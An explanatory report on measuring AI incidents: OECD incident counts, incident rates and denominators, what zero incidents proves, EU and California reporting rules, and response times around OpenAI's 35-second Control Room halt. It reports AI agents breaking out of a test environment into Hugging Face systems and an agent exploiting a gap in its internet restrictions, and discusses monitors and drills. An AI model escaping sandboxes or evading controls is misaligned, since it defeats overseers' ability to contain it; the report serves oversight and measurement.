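The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically, using software that scans 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. A language model helps classify them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, if articles about an event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. For example, an event with one article about an injury and two about the danger of injury would count as a hazard.

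The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards on November 12, 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. The total is a poor measure of harm. Of 17 entries dated November 12, eight were hazards, including the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile, a $30 million investment in a maker of drone software, and a speech by a Federal Reserve governor about jobs. Two other entries concerned the alleged use of smart glasses to cheat in the same South Korean tax accountants' exam.

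Monthly incident figures are lower but still far above the AI Incident Database's. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a peak of 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

The OECD also compares the number of incidents with the amount of news about AI. Its *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that reported incidents were rising while their share of AI-related news events stayed stable. According to the monitor's website, that share has now fallen. This comparison corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but the amount of news doesn't measure how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news even if no system had become safer.

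A common format for incident reports could make the records easier to combine, which is the aim of the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). A shared format would also help researchers remove duplicates and distinguish fatal incidents from those that only caused embarrassment. To calculate incident rates, they would still need to know how often people used the systems.

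### Turning a count into a rate

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reported that people sent ChatGPT a billion messages a day in December 2024. If one message in a million had led to harm, there would have been 1,000 cases a day, enough to match the AI Incident Database's total for 2024 in less than six hours. Either harm was much rarer than that or the database missed nearly all of it, and the count does not show which.

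An organisation can do better with its own records. The lender's chatbot caused six incidents in the first year and eight in the second, while customers used it far more:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 15 | 5 |

The incident rate fell by two-thirds, even though the count rose from six to eight. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate had stayed the same, the first year would have had six or more of the 14 incidents only about 4% of the time.

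But the lender may have missed more incidents in the second year. Suppose staff noticed half of them in the first year and only one in six in the second, because the number of conversations quadrupled while the team stayed the same size. There would then have been 12 incidents in the first year and 48 in the second, or 30 per million conversations in both years.

Checking a random sample of transcripts every year would help to rule this out for common faults. If the chatbot misquotes a fee in one conversation in 500, a sample of 2,000 should contain about four cases, whether or not anyone complained. But at 30 serious incidents per million conversations, the same sample would most likely contain none.

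An incident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. If an average conversation contains five messages, the lender could report one incident per million messages instead of five per million conversations. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds safer. The loan-screening model caused only two incidents in the second year, but if it handled 40,000 applications, its rate was 50 per million, ten times the chatbot's rate per million conversations. A fair comparison over time must use the same denominator each year, and a comparison between systems must also account for how much harm each incident did.

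Incident rates for some systems have an obvious denominator, such as miles driven for a robotaxi, but there is no obvious one for AI agents. One task might take an agent two minutes and another a whole day, so an agent that moved on to longer jobs could have more incidents per task while making fewer mistakes per hour of work.

### What zero incidents proves

Suppose the lender's chatbot has handled 1.6 million conversations without ever sending one customer's whole file to another. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent uses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in *n*, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases at all.

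For the lender, the limit is 3 divided by 1.6 million, or about 1.9 per million conversations. Its clean record is therefore consistent with a fault that would expose about three customers' files in the next 1.6 million conversations. The chatbot would need 30 million conversations without a case to show that the rate is below one in ten million. Even then, the result would apply only to the version that customers had used, because a later update could introduce the fault.

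The absence of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when the incidents in question are catastrophes. A frontier developer with a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one, while a developer with a 1% annual chance has a 95% chance. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore likely for both developers, even though the first one's annual risk is five times as high.

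Researchers could pool the records of several developers. If 12 developers each went five years without a catastrophe, that would be 60 years of experience, and the rule of thumb would give an upper limit of 5% per developer per year. Most people would still consider that far too high. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every developer and stays constant, which is hard to believe when each model is more capable than the last.

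Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, so they can provide information sooner. OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents on September 16, 2026, and was introducing a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A new reporting process will probably produce more reports, at least at first. An index that deducted points for each disclosure would reward companies for not looking for problems. It makes more sense to give credit for reporting near misses and then judge whether the same faults recur.

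### Incidents that developers must report

Laws can make incident data less dependent on news reports and voluntary disclosure. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* notes that the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025 and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Both require developers to report some incidents, but they define those incidents narrowly.

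| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
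| When | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

California counts deception as an incident only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

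Many informative failures could fall below these thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unless someone was injured, California's rules would cover this incident only if it counted as the kind of deception described above. The lender's faulty loan decisions would never be reportable in California. In the EU, a separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

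Even a single developer can use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, says that its older safety framework may define the term differently. A yearly total from OpenAI would be hard to interpret unless the company also gave the definition it used.

So far the laws have produced little that researchers can use. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. The EU Act does not oblige the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. If California's total is zero, that will prove very little, because it will cover only a handful of developers over a year or two. Neither law requires developers to include the number of people using their models in incident reports, so nobody could calculate an incident rate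 from the totals.

The laws could still help regulators learn from individual cases. To measure progress, regulators would also need data on near misses, the amount of use, and when the developer noticed and stopped each problem.

### Time to detect, contain and fix

Response times are useful because they are directly linked to harm and change more often than disasters happen. Suppose that on March 1 the lender's chatbot starts misquoting a fee in one conversation in 500. A customer complains on March 11, staff switch the chatbot off on March 12, and engineers finish the repair on April 3. The lender took ten days to detect the fault, one more to contain it and another 22 to fix it.

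The chatbot handled about 4,400 conversations a day and misled roughly 97 customers in the 11 days before staff switched it off. Detecting the problem in two days instead of ten would have spared about 70 of them, but repairing it in five days instead of 22 would have spared none, because the chatbot was already off. Managers who saw only a 33-day "time to resolve" would miss this difference and might spend money on faster repairs.

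Better detection can raise an organisation's average detection time. Suppose a lender detected three faults last year, each after ten days. This year it finds three similar faults just as quickly, and an improved test also uncovers an older one after 400 days. Its average detection time rises from ten days to about 108. The average leaves out faults that nobody finds, so the organisation that misses the most may report the lowest figure.

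### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number with a system called Control Room before producing any output. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the software produces no output. The halt does not depend on the job's own code, which is a sensible design because researchers often change that code.

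OpenAI defines the figure as the maximum time between Control Room receiving an instruction and further progress becoming impossible, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the starting point as a "decision to intervene", which is the same moment only if whoever decides sends the instruction immediately.

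An incident in September shows how much of a response lies outside the 35 seconds. An agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the timings:

| Step | Time taken | Do the 35 seconds cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour to an alert | 15 minutes | No |
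| From the alert to a person's review | 3 minutes | No |
| From the start of the review to the manual shutdown | About 2.5 hours | Only the part after a halt order |

The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. If they had taken two hours to decide, the agent would have run for 2 hours and 18 minutes even with an instant shutdown.

Comparing the whole response with OpenAI's targets from August is a better test of the company's risk management than the speed of its off switch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, the alert met the first target. If the second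 target applied to this run, staff missed it by about two hours.

The figure also covers only the model's output, and only in research systems, not customer products. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of a research job may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. If an agent had already started a program or copied a password, stopping its output would not undo that.

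### Making response times comparable and hard to game

Companies would first need to measure response time between the same two events. NIST has not published the effectiveness metrics it planned, and each developer can choose whichever interval suits it. A more demanding interval would begin with the first harmful or forbidden action, as reconstructed from logs, and end when neither the model nor anything it had started could do more damage. By that definition, the response in September took at least two and three-quarter hours.

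A company should also report its slowest response time and the number of incidents next to the median, because an average or a best case can hide the most harmful incident. Suppose a company stops nine incidents in one minute each and a tenth in ten hours. The median is one minute and the mean is about 61 minutes, but the ten-hour incident may have done nearly all the harm.

A company can shorten its response times by automatically shutting down every job its monitor flags, but this also stops legitimate work. If ten of 10,000 jobs break the rules and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, automatic shutdowns would interrupt about 100 legitimate jobs, and staff might respond by making the monitor less sensitive. Response times are therefore incomplete without the numbers of false alarms and missed violations. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room,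 how many false alerts led to a shutdown, or any independent test of its speed.

Surprise drills would solve several of these problems. An outside tester could plant a harmless rule violation in a random job, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long the company took to notice and stop it. The tester would know when each violation began and which ones the company missed. Companies could not improve their results by failing to report incidents, and response times could be measured without waiting for a real disaster.

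OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, so drills of this kind seem feasible, though the company runs those tests itself. A tester would need to keep the schedule and the type of violation secret, since a monitor trained on last year's drills could catch those violations and miss others. Computing power is also a constraint. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

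The number of drills also limits what they can prove. If a company stopped all 60 planted violations within an hour, its failure rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of thumb. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 300 drills without a failure, which is a lot of work but much quicker than waiting for 300 real incidents.
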